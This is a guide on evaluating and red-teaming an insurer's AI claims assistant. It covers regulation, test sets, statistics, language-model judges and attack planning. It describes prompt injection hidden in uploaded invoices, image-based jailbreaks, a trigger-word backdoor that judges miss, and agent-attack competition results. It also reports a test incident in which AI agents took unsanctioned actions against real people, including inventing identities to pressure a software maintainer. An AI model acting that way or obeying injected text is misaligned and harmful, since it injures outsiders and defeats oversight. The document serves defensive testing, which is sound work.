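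The card also covers dangers that an insurer cannot test for, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But a developer's success rate for hidden instructions applies only to its own attacks and test set-up. The vendor may have added a document reader that strips out white text, or one that makes that text easier for the model to read. All four harms in the table depend on the insurer's policies, data and software, so the insurer has to test for them itself or get evidence from the vendor about the finished product.

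Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* notes that leaderboard benchmarks are often insufficient for testing a whole system, but buyers seem to rely on them anyway. A report described in TechTouchAsia's *Resaro, Partnership on AI further AI quality assurance discussion at ATxSummit* (2026) finds that deployers typically choose products based on vendors' benchmark scores and demonstrations. Resaro, which co-published the report, sells AI testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. A deployer may be justified in rejecting a model because of a bad result in its system card, but needs more evidence than a good result there to release an assistant built on it.

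### The legal minimum in the United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Executive Office of the President known as M-25-21, sets the minimum for US federal agencies but doesn't bind private insurers. The minimum applies to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as safety, civil rights or access to insurance.

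Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. An agency that can't inspect the model must find another way to test, such as querying the service directly or giving the vendor test data and getting results back. The second method lets the vendor see the test. The memorandum separately encourages agencies to make sure vendors don't train their systems on test data. A buyer that shares test data should keep some cases back and run them itself.

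The agency must also complete an impact assessment, which covers the expected benefit compared with existing processes, the quality of the data, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who wasn't involved in development reviews the assessment, and the person accepting the risk signs it. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) notes that the previous administration's memorandum gave the review to the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board, so agencies now have more choice of reviewer. The current memorandum contains no numerical pass mark, so an agency could set a very low one and still comply.

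Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. The agency must let people opt in or out where possible, and must still apply the safeguards where practicable.

Agencies had already used the words "principal basis" to exempt some uses, and in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI for evaluating job applicants generally isn't high-impact either. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting it. But under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OPM's reasoning also depends on officials actually doing that review, and an agency that hasn't checked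 whether they do has little basis for using that argument to avoid testing.

### The legal minimum in the European Union

The EU AI Act puts most of the duty to test on providers, the organisations that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name. For the insurer's assistant, the provider is the product company, or the insurer if it builds the assistant itself. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

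| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, including the largest |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as pricing life and health insurance |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Providers of the largest models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must already evaluate them and conduct and document adversarial testing. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) directs that testing at risks large enough to affect the whole EU market, for example through public health or security. It doesn't require developers to check whether a model correctly interprets an insurance exclusion for gradual water damage.

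The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to set a pass mark. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, they must test each system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. They must also consider foreseeable misuse and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act lets providers choose the thresholds.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. They don't have to test it before using it. Some deployers, including public bodies and companies that use AI to price life and health insurance, must also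 assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires that assessment to describe the use, the people it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm and the response if they occur. These requirements cover the early steps of a hazard analysis but don't include tests or pass marks.

The insurer's assistant probably isn't high-risk. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that draft Commission guidelines exclude systems used solely for claims management from the high-risk insurance category, which in any case covers only life and health insurance. The transparency rules still apply if the insurer has customers in the EU, so the assistant's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious.

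High-risk systems in the December 2027 group may remain exempt from the new rules for years if they reach the market before that deadline. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules apply to these systems only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A buyer who wants the evidence sooner has to ask for it in the contract.

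### What NIST and ISO ask a tester to do

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for a tester to record the intended use and the people affected, choose measures for the most significant risks, and write down any risks that the team can't or won't measure. It also calls for regular assessment by people who didn't build the system, and for a decision on whether to go ahead. NIST lets each organisation set its own acceptable level of risk.

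Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, an organisation must assess risks and effects on people, document how it will test a system and by what criteria, and confirm that the system meets its requirements before release. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does this. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) points out that the standard doesn't specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risk is acceptable. MLCommons was promoting its own assurance programme, but the criticism is fair. If the vendor offers the insurer an ISO certificate, the insurer should ask which criteria the vendor wrote down for the claims assistant, when it wrote them, and how the assistant scored.

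## Measuring performance on the organisation's own cases

To score an assistant against written criteria, a vendor needs a set of cases with known answers. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose AI agents serve real users, and 15 had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Those teams relied on user feedback, on watching the live system, and on A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Of the other five, one wrote its test set from scratch with experts, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. In a separate survey, 74 percent of respondents had people check outputs and 52 percent used a language model as a judge, but only 31 people answered that question.

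One of the 20 teams helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, which is fairly similar to the insurer's claims work. The team learned about errors only later, through consequences such as financial losses or patients waiting for approval. Collecting and labelling its test data took months.

### Vibe checks

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, identified ten evaluation practices from interviews with 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Most of the practitioners build products on other companies' models.

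| Practice | Practitioners (of 19) |
| --- | --- |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with domain experts | 15 |
| Turning vague qualities into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing practical metrics | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Agreeing internally on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Vibe checks | 12 |
| Turning ad hoc methods into reusable tools | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
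| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |

In what practitioners call a vibe check, someone tries the system informally and judges how the answers feel. Van der Maden and colleagues defend this as a necessary adaptation to language models, because a general-purpose model comes with no test set for the product, users disagree about what a good answer is, and familiar metrics often don't reflect what users experience. One practitioner recalled a behaviour that technical staff considered a bug but that delighted the user. Another team didn't learn that its chatbot sounded patronising until a young Black woman tried it.

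The argument for informal testing is convincing for the first days of testing. Nobody can write a test for a patronising tone before someone has noticed it, and a few people trying the assistant for an afternoon will find faults that no one had listed. One practitioner kept notes on what felt wrong and turned them into written criteria.

The study is less convincing as a reason to stop at informal methods, because it reports what practitioners said about their own work and didn't compare how products turned out with and without more formal testing. One interviewee's team "ended up with just some sort of vibe, feeling" because it was struggling to find a good method, which sounds more like a lack of know-how than an adaptation. Eleven of the 19 practitioners were trying to make their informal methods repeatable, and most hadn't got as far as they wanted.

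A vibe check also can't measure a failure rate. If an assistant gets one question in 50 wrong, a manager who tries 20 typical questions has a 67 percent chance of seeing no errors. The real chance is probably higher, because people tend to try questions they expect to work.

Large companies also rely heavily on manual checking. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and surveyed its developers. Fewer than 3 percent of the people they emailed replied. Of the 332 responses, 182 covered work with language models, and 76.6 percent of respondents reported manual effort in evaluation. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport this figure as a share of teams' effort. They also write that only 36.3 percent of teams have proper evaluation mechanisms, but in the original that figure appears next to the complaint that teams lack them.

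### Building the test set

The insurer has no conversations with the assistant yet, so it should start with a random sample of last year's emails, web chats and call transcripts. The sample should cover the whole year, because one from June will contain few mentions of burst pipes. Someone needs to remove personal details before the vendor sees any of the records.

Customers may write differently to a chatbot, so the insurer should add real conversations once the pilot produces them. Pan and colleagues found that teams in unrelated fields did much the same. The teams started with a small set of trusted questions and answers, collected user interactions, and had experts review new cases before adding them. At Microsoft, 42.1 percent of respondents said they depended heavily on synthetic test cases, often written by a language model, because they had limited access to real data. Synthetic cases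 are useful mainly for testing rare combinations of events.

A random sample will contain few of the cases that cost the most. If 2 percent of questions concern flooding, a sample of 600 will include about 12. The insurer can add 200 flood questions from its archive but must report the two scores separately. Suppose the assistant gets 570 of the 600 random cases right (95 percent) and 160 of the 200 flood cases (80 percent). Pooling them gives 91 percent, which understates the assistant's overall accuracy and hides its much lower accuracy on flood questions. If it has 400 flood conversations a month, at 80 percent accuracy it will give 80 customers a wrong answer about flood cover.

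Adjusters should write the reference answers. Because many wordings can be correct, each reference should list the facts a reply must contain, the promises it must not make, and the policy clause that settles the question, rather than give a single sample reply. In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 43.3 percent of respondents had built checks that accept a range of answers. Two adjusters should each write a reference for the same case separately, then compare the two. If they can't agree on what the policy covers, the correct reply is probably to pass the customer to a person. The case should stay in the test, because dropping it would make the test easier than the real work.

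Finally, the insurer should split the cases. The builders can use 200 during development. Someone outside the project keeps the rest hidden from them, with 600 for the release test and another 600 for each retest. If the assistant scores 97 percent on the development cases and 91 percent on the hidden ones, the builders have probably tuned it to the cases they could see.

### Running each case several times

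In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 programming tasks ten times in each of 12 configurations. Scores from identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero didn't remove the variation. Small differences early in a run led the agents to different solutions.

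One of these agents solved 34.4 percent of tasks in an average run. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. Stronger models seem steadier, though the evidence is thin. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tests agents that diagnose the causes of faults, three identical runs on a weaker model scored 62, 69 and 76 percent. On a stronger model, runs differed by at most 4.5 points. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) also found large differences between runs on office work. On an expense reimbursement task, two models had the same best score, but one couldn't reproduce it.

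Repeated runs show the insurer whether its assistant's errors are consistent or random. An assistant that averages 90 percent might fail on the same tenth of questions every time, or it might have a one in ten chance of failing on any question. The first assistant would get 90 percent of cases right in all five of five runs, and the second only 59 percent (0.9⁵). The insurer can send the questions the first assistant gets wrong to staff. With the second, it can't predict which customers will get a wrong answer, and two neighbours with the same policy may get different answers about the same storm.

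But repeated runs are a poor substitute for more cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The insurer wants the second, because next month's customers will send new questions. NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, explains that this estimate has a wider margin of error because it also depends on which questions happened to be in the test.

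Suppose a third of the variation in the assistant's results comes from rerunning the same case, the rest comes from differences between cases, and adjusters have time to mark 1,000 answers. For a score of 90 percent, running 200 cases five times each gives a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, while running 1,000 different cases once each reduces it to about 1.9 points. The insurer should therefore spend most of its marking time on new cases and save repeated runs for the expensive ones, such as flood claims.

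### What 180 correct out of 200 establishes

Suppose an early version of the assistant answers 180 of the 200 development cases correctly. Its score is 90 percent, but another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The Wilson interval, which the software library *evalci* (2026) calculates, gives a range for the true accuracy:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

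Here *p* is the score (0.90), *n* is the number of cases (200), and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The result is 0.892 plus or minus 0.042, or about 85 to 93 percent. At 20,000 conversations a month, that range means about 1,300 to 3,000 wrong answers.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same range for 200 cases. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such intervals are too narrow for small test sets, and looking at only one type of claim can leave few cases. If the assistant gets 19 of 20 theft questions right, the textbook interval runs from 85 to an impossible 105 percent, while the Wilson interval runs from 76 to 99 percent.

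Suppose the vendor then rewrites the assistant's instructions, and the new version gets 184 of the same 200 cases right, or 92 percent. Because both versions answered the same questions, the useful evidence is in the cases where one was right and the other wrong. McNemar's test, which *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) sets out in its exact form, treats each such case as a coin toss. If the new version fixed ten answers and broke six, two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven 45 percent of the time.

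At best, the new version fixed four answers and broke none. If the two versions were equally good, a split that uneven would still occur 12.5 percent of the time, well above the usual 5 percent threshold. Scores of 90 and 92 percent on 200 cases therefore can't establish that the new version is better, whichever answers changed. If the versions' results differ on 8 percent of cases, the insurer would need about 1,600 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true improvement of two points.

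That calculation also assumes that each version would always give the same answers, but some would change if it were run again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment that compared single scores from two identical systems. Up to 26 percent of the comparisons looked statistically significant. If the new instructions cost nothing, the insurer may as well use them, since they are somewhat more likely to be better. It shouldn't pay extra for them or tell its board that accuracy has improved.

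### Tracing a bad score to its cause

Seventeen of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study had evaluation results that they couldn't turn into improvements. The researchers call this the "results-actionability gap". A low score might come from the wording of the instructions, the model, its settings, or the search for relevant documents, and these parts affect one another. One practitioner asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5 for "groundedness", meaning how well answers match the source documents. The best reply was to monitor trends. Nobody answered when the practitioner asked whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score.

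A pass mark agreed in advance lets a team decide whether a score is good enough, but it doesn't locate the fault. The researchers recommend planning evaluation from the start of design, keeping notes on why outputs fail, and changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect. Measuring the effect of a single change is hard because it is often smaller than the noise. *CausalOdyssey (2026)*, a study of a system that suggests rare disease diagnoses, reran its test with one component removed at a time. The removed components couldn't affect the ranking of diseases, yet the score moved by up to 2.4 points on 624 cases. A team that didn't know this might have concluded that one component was harming performance.

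The insurer can learn more from individual failures. For every test case, the vendor should save the policy clauses the assistant looked up, the text it extracted from any document, and the model version. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the policy covers a slow leak. The tester can paste the correct exclusion into the conversation and run the case again several times. If the answers are then right, the search was probably at fault; otherwise, the problem is more likely the model or its instructions. Sorting 20 failures this way takes an afternoon and gives the vendor something specific to fix.

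### Using a language model as a judge

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many teams use a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the answer and a set of criteria, and returns a score or a verdict. It can also compare two answers, but its choice may depend on their order, so testers should run each comparison in both orders. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes agreement with human ratings as the main check on a judge. It cites a review of healthcare uses that found judges agreed well with clinicians on objective criteria such as factual accuracy.

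At Microsoft, 50.6 percent of respondents had used a model as a judge, and only 3.3 percent had tried it and found it useless. But some called the judges "flaky" because they gave different verdicts on similar answers. A team can measure this by running the judge again on the same answers. When *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) did so three times, the overall score moved by less than two points. Nahar and colleagues also found teams using judges where a mechanical check would be better, such as to check the syntax of computer code. The insurer doesn't need a language model to check whether a payment request matches the invoice total.

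To check its judge, the insurer can have two adjusters mark 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. It shouldn't rely on simple agreement, because if 180 of the answers are right, a judge that approved everything would agree with the adjusters 90 percent of the time. If a judge catches 14 of the 20 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 9 of the 180 right ones, it agrees with the adjusters on 92.5 percent of answers, even though it misses 30 percent of the wrong ones. The accuracy calculated from its verdicts, 88.5 percent, is close to the true 90 because its two kinds of mistake partly cancel out.

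The insurer should therefore record both error rates, with separate figures for serious errors such as false promises of cover. Twenty wrong answers are too few to measure the first rate well (the 95 percent interval for 14 out of 20 runs from 48 to 85 percent), so the insurer should add wrong answers from earlier tests. Adjusters also make mistakes, and their disagreements need to be settled before anyone attributes an error to the judge. In Pan and colleagues' case studies, every team that used a judge also kept human reviewers. Some teams sent experts the answers the judge had rated with low confidence, along with a random sample of those it had rated with high confidence.

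A judge can score every answer correctly and still miss a change to the system. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) changed one part of a system at a time, such as its model, instructions, tools or source documents, and designed each change to preserve the outputs that their tests checked. Fixed scoring rules accepted 88.6 percent of the altered systems' outputs, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, accepted 94.1 percent.

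The claim that stronger judges miss more is less certain than the title suggests. Compared with the unaltered system, acceptance fell by 9.0 points under the rules, 10.6 points with a small open model as judge, and 5.6 points with GPT-5-nano. Many of the accepted answers were also correct, so a judge of answer quality was right to accept them.

The more worrying result came from a hidden instruction that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. One altered system made exactly the same decisions as the original on the ordinary tests, so no judge could have detected the change from those results. On 58 prompts containing the trigger, 81 percent of its outputs were harmful. Su and colleagues used synthetic tasks and fairly small models, but tests without the trigger would miss such an instruction with real tasks and larger models too.

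At the insurer, the more likely cause is a vendor that replaces the document reader after the test without saying so. Su and colleagues propose recording a digital fingerprint of each component with the test results and comparing these fingerprints with those of the system that goes live. Harmless edits will also change a fingerprint, so someone has to review each mismatch. The record also has to cover every component. In one experiment, the researchers hid the instruction in a component their own list had left out, and the fingerprints still matched.

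### What a high average can hide

Language models can do well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a theoretical model to explain why this makes averages misleading. Suppose a bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans between its supports, and longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 metres underfoot should refuse to cross, even though the 5-metre average looks safe.

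In the full model, the supports are questions whose answers the AI knows, scattered at random with density λ. The AI's expected error grows with the gap between them. A randomly chosen task falls in a gap that is, on average, twice as long as the average gap, so the expected error is 1/(3λ), double the estimate based on the average gap. A user who can't tell safe tasks from dangerous ones should adopt the AI only if they can tolerate at least that much error. Doubling the density halves the gaps, but the same share of tasks still falls in the relatively long ones. A user who can identify the safe tasks benefits even from an AI that is too unreliable to use on everything.

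This is theory, and Gans doesn't estimate how jagged any real system is. He cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The insurer can avoid part of the problem by drawing its cases from real traffic, because hard questions then appear in the test as often as customers ask them. But a correctly weighted average can still hide a group of customers whom the assistant serves much worse than staff do.

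Suppose the insurer's staff give wrong answers in 5 percent of all conversations, while the assistant is wrong in 3 percent of routine ones but 40 percent of those about gradual water damage, which many policies exclude.

| Type of conversation | Number a month | Staff errors | Assistant errors | Errors if staff handle water damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 19,000 | 950 | 570 | 570 |
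| Gradual water damage | 1,000 | 50 | 400 | 50 |
| All | 20,000 | 1,000 | 970 | 620 |

The assistant's average is slightly better than the staff's, so a manager who looked only at the bottom row might approve it for everything. Customers would then get eight times as many wrong answers about water damage as they get from staff, and a mistake there could leave a family with a large repair bill. The manager would have to test staff and the assistant on the same types of question to spot this. In Pan and colleagues' survey, just 39 percent of respondents compared their agents with existing software or people.

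Gans suggests reporting the worst results by group of tasks alongside the average. The insurer will need extra cases for this, since a random sample of 600 would include only about 30 on gradual water damage. It should also retest the worst group on new cases, because if it compares 20 groups, one may look bad by chance. Sending water damage questions to staff works only if the assistant recognises them. If the assistant misses a quarter of them, it will still answer 250 a month and get about 100 wrong, so the insurer has to test the routing too.

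## Planning and running a red-team exercise

Past claims are good test cases for ordinary mistakes, but they predate the assistant, so they contain no attacks on it. The insurer needs people to invent attacks before it can apply the pass marks it set for leaked data and unauthorised payment requests.

### Who might cause harm, and what they want

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each of Microsoft's findings under five headings: the system, the actor the tester imitates, the techniques used, the weakness that made them work, and the impact. They recommend planning backwards from the impact. A team that starts with an impact, such as paying a false claim, can look for every way of causing it, including ways that don't involve the language model, whereas starting with a list of well-known attacks shows only which of those attacks work.

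Microsoft's testers imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, as well as malicious ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't looking for it. An attacker who tricks the assistant into insulting him is unlikely to be hurt much, but the same reply may badly hurt a customer whose house has just burned down.

For the insurer, the list of actors might look like this.

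| Actor | What they want | Route | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudster | Payment for a false claim | Uploaded documents | A method that works repeatedly |
| Dishonest repairer | Approval of inflated bills | Invoices that honest customers upload | Many claims affected at once |
| Customer's ex-partner | The customer's new address | Chat, using a known policy number | Physical danger to the customer |
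| Bored or angry user | An embarrassing screenshot | Chat | Abusive replies in the newspapers |
| Customer in distress | Help after a fire or burglary | Chat | The assistant ignores a sign of danger |

The dishonest repairer is easy to overlook because the person who uploads the invoice has done nothing wrong. A rule that blocks suspicious customers wouldn't stop this attack.

### Scope, access and isolation

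The scope should list the parts of the system that testers may attack, such as the chat, the document reader, the claims software and the screen where adjusters approve payments. It should also name everyone who has given permission, including the vendor, and the model's developer if the developer's rules require it.

The insurer then decides how much to tell the testers. They will probably find more in two weeks with the assistant's instructions and logs than through the customer chat alone. It seems better to share this information, and to record that the testers had it, even though withholding it would make the test look more realistic, because a real fraudster may have months to learn how the assistant works.

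The model's abilities also affect the scope. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger models in one Microsoft family were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them more likely to follow malicious ones. Some attacks are a waste of time on a small model because it can't interpret the input. If the vendor moves to a more capable model, the insurer should add those attacks to the next test.

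Testers should attack a separate copy of the system, with invented customers and a payment system that can't pay anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious incident in July 2026 because its test wasn't isolated from the outside world. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It had left internet access on so that the AI agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

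In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test, and AISI discovered the behaviour only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

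AISI chose to allow internet access, but a test can also reach outsiders by mistake. Anthropic found four other incidents in tests built by one evaluation partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

The insurer's assistant is unlikely to hack anyone, but if the test copy is still connected to the live email system, it could send strange messages to real repairers. If it is connected to the live claims software, an adjuster in another office might approve one of its fake payment requests. Before the exercise starts, an engineer should try to connect from the test copy to systems outside the test environment and confirm that every attempt fails. Someone with the authority to stop the test should watch it while it runs.

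### Choosing the testers

Security staff know how to look for weaknesses in the systems around the model. In one of Microsoft's exercises, testers found that a video-processing product used an outdated component, which let a specially made file reach internal systems. This was a well-known type of flaw that had nothing to do with the AI, and a team of only people skilled at tricking chatbots could easily have missed it.

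Claims experts know how people cheat insurers and can tell whether an answer is dangerous. Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models adequate for simple judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. A reply that tells a family to throw away damaged furniture before anyone has photographed it contains nothing offensive, and only someone who knows claims would recognise the harm.

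Experts can't replace customers as testers, though. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One was an engineer who had worked on an AI therapy product. Psychologists had advised the team, but their standard questionnaires confused or annoyed users when an AI delivered them. The insurer should invite some customers to try the assistant, including people who write in limited English or another language. When Microsoft tested models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't know whether this holds for languages with less training data.

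An outside firm can bring experience from other products and fewer assumptions about the one being tested. One interviewee in China said that internal testers who knew how developers had trained a model tended to look for the bugs they expected from that training. But an outside firm won't know the insurer's policies or its fraud history. For a two-week exercise, the insurer could use two security engineers, two fraud investigators and an outside specialist, with a dozen customers joining for a day.

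Testers may have to read a lot of disturbing material, so they need to be able to stop and get support. Most of the companies in the Chinese study offered no formal psychological help.

### The main kinds of failure

Hostile text in documents is the risk most specific to language models. A model receives both its instructions and the customer's documents as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those in the documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input could produce any output. The insurer should therefore ask what the assistant could do if hostile text in an invoice controlled its output.

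Testers should list everything an AI assistant's account can do, including actions the assistant has never taken. A claims assistant needs to open payment requests, but the vendor may have given it an account that can also change customers' bank details. If the assistant can read every claim file, a cleverly worded question might make it reveal another customer's. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a model will reveal any private information in its input, which is another reason for the claims software to withhold other customers' files.

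Harmful content includes abuse, discrimination and help with crimes, such as advice on exaggerating a claim. Some of it is noticeable only when testers compare many replies. One picture of a male boss and a female secretary is little evidence that an image generator has a gender bias, so Microsoft's testers wrote prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, ran each one 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

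Replies that contain nothing offensive can also harm ordinary users. Microsoft has tested how chatbots respond to users who are grieving or say they intend to hurt themselves. A customer reporting a broken door might mention that her husband broke it and she is afraid to go home. An assistant that only asks for a photograph of the door has failed her, but a test of coverage advice might mark that reply as correct.

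These failures can combine. In one Microsoft exercise, the red team used several weaknesses in sequence to extract private user data. Testers should therefore record small faults, because a harmless-looking leak of internal information may make a later attack possible.

### Probing by hand, then with tools

Testers should begin by testing the assistant by hand, because they need to learn how it behaves before they can tell which attacks are worth repeating. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, which usually require full access to the model. One model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the request was in an image. Because the insurer's customers upload photographs, its testers should cover images as thoroughly as text.

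Automated tools can then produce variations of a promising attack, send each one many times and initially assess the replies. Microsoft developed a free tool for this, PyRIT, after it had too many products to test entirely by hand. People still chose which risks to test, designed the attacks that combined several weaknesses, and judged the difficult replies.

The interviewees in China were more sceptical. Of the 15 in the main part of the study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the existing ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their work. But one tester used ChatGPT to rewrite pieces of false information into many versions, and the whole team adopted the method. The interviews also predate current AI agents, which are much better at finding weaknesses, so the insurer shouldn't reject automation on this evidence, but it should have people check the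 results.

### Reading an attack success rate

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If an automated run finds that 2 percent of attempts succeed, that chance is about 64 percent for 50 attempts and 87 percent for 100. A low success rate per attempt may therefore offer little protection against someone who can keep trying.

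This also makes it important to know how a published success rate was calculated. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported an 89 percent success rate for its own attack and 31 percent for a rival. The study counted its own attack as successful if at least one of 392 replies was harmful, but gave the rival only one reply. With 392 tries, a request with a 1 percent chance of success per try will succeed at least once 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests, with no special attack, to an old Meta model 50 times each, using a setting that made its replies unusually random. At least one reply was harmful for 83 percent of the requests.

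The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect the next, but neither is probably true. Suppose testers try 1,000 forged invoices, of which 20 work every time and 980 never work, for a success rate of 2 percent. A fraudster who picks one of these invoices at random and uploads it 50 times has a 2 percent chance of success. A fraudster who uploads 50 different ones has a chance close to the 64 percent that the formula gives. A fraudster who has already found an invoice that works will succeed every time and can sell it to others.

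The formula leaves out two effects of failed attempts. Attackers learn from them, which raises their chances of success. The insurer can also learn from them and lock an account after the third suspicious document, which lowers those chances.

Separate runs of a test may not be independent. In AISI's July incident, one agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, but they shouldn't be counted as nine independent cases of misbehaviour. The insurer should reset the test copy between runs, so that a payment request left over from one attempt doesn't make the next attempt easier.

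A judge's mistakes can badly distort a low success rate. If the true rate is *p*, and the judge catches a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, it will report a rate of *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) on average. For example, if the true rate is 2 percent and the judge catches 90 percent of successes but wrongly flags 3 percent of failures, it will report 4.7 percent, and most of the reported successes will be false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have a true rate of 50 percent and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each, yet it reports 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other. Someone should check every success the judge reports and a sample of the failures.

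### What the public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents for a share of $171,800. Gray Swan AI ran it in March and April 2025, and AISI and several AI developers sponsored it. In 44 simulated settings, participants tried to make the agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models, and participants got every model to break every kind of rule at least once.

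The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 (3.4 percent) succeeded. The researchers report a higher overall success rate, 12.7 percent, because they divided by user sessions, and a session could include many attempts. By that measure, attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7 percent of the time, and attacks hidden in outside material, such as documents and web pages, succeeded 27.1 percent of the time. The gap was larger for forbidden actions, at 4.2 percent for direct attacks and 36.8 percent for hidden ones. An assistant that reads strangers' invoices and opens payment requests is exposed to this higher risk, because an invoice could hide instructions to open a forbidden payment request.

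The researchers also collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per rule, models broke between 20 and 60 percent of the rules. With ten attempts, most models broke nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the result shows what a person with a library of proven attacks could do, but would be a poor estimate for an amateur fraudster.

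*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition on the same platform. The competition covered only attacks hidden in outside material. In most settings, an attack counted only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
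| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Settings | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

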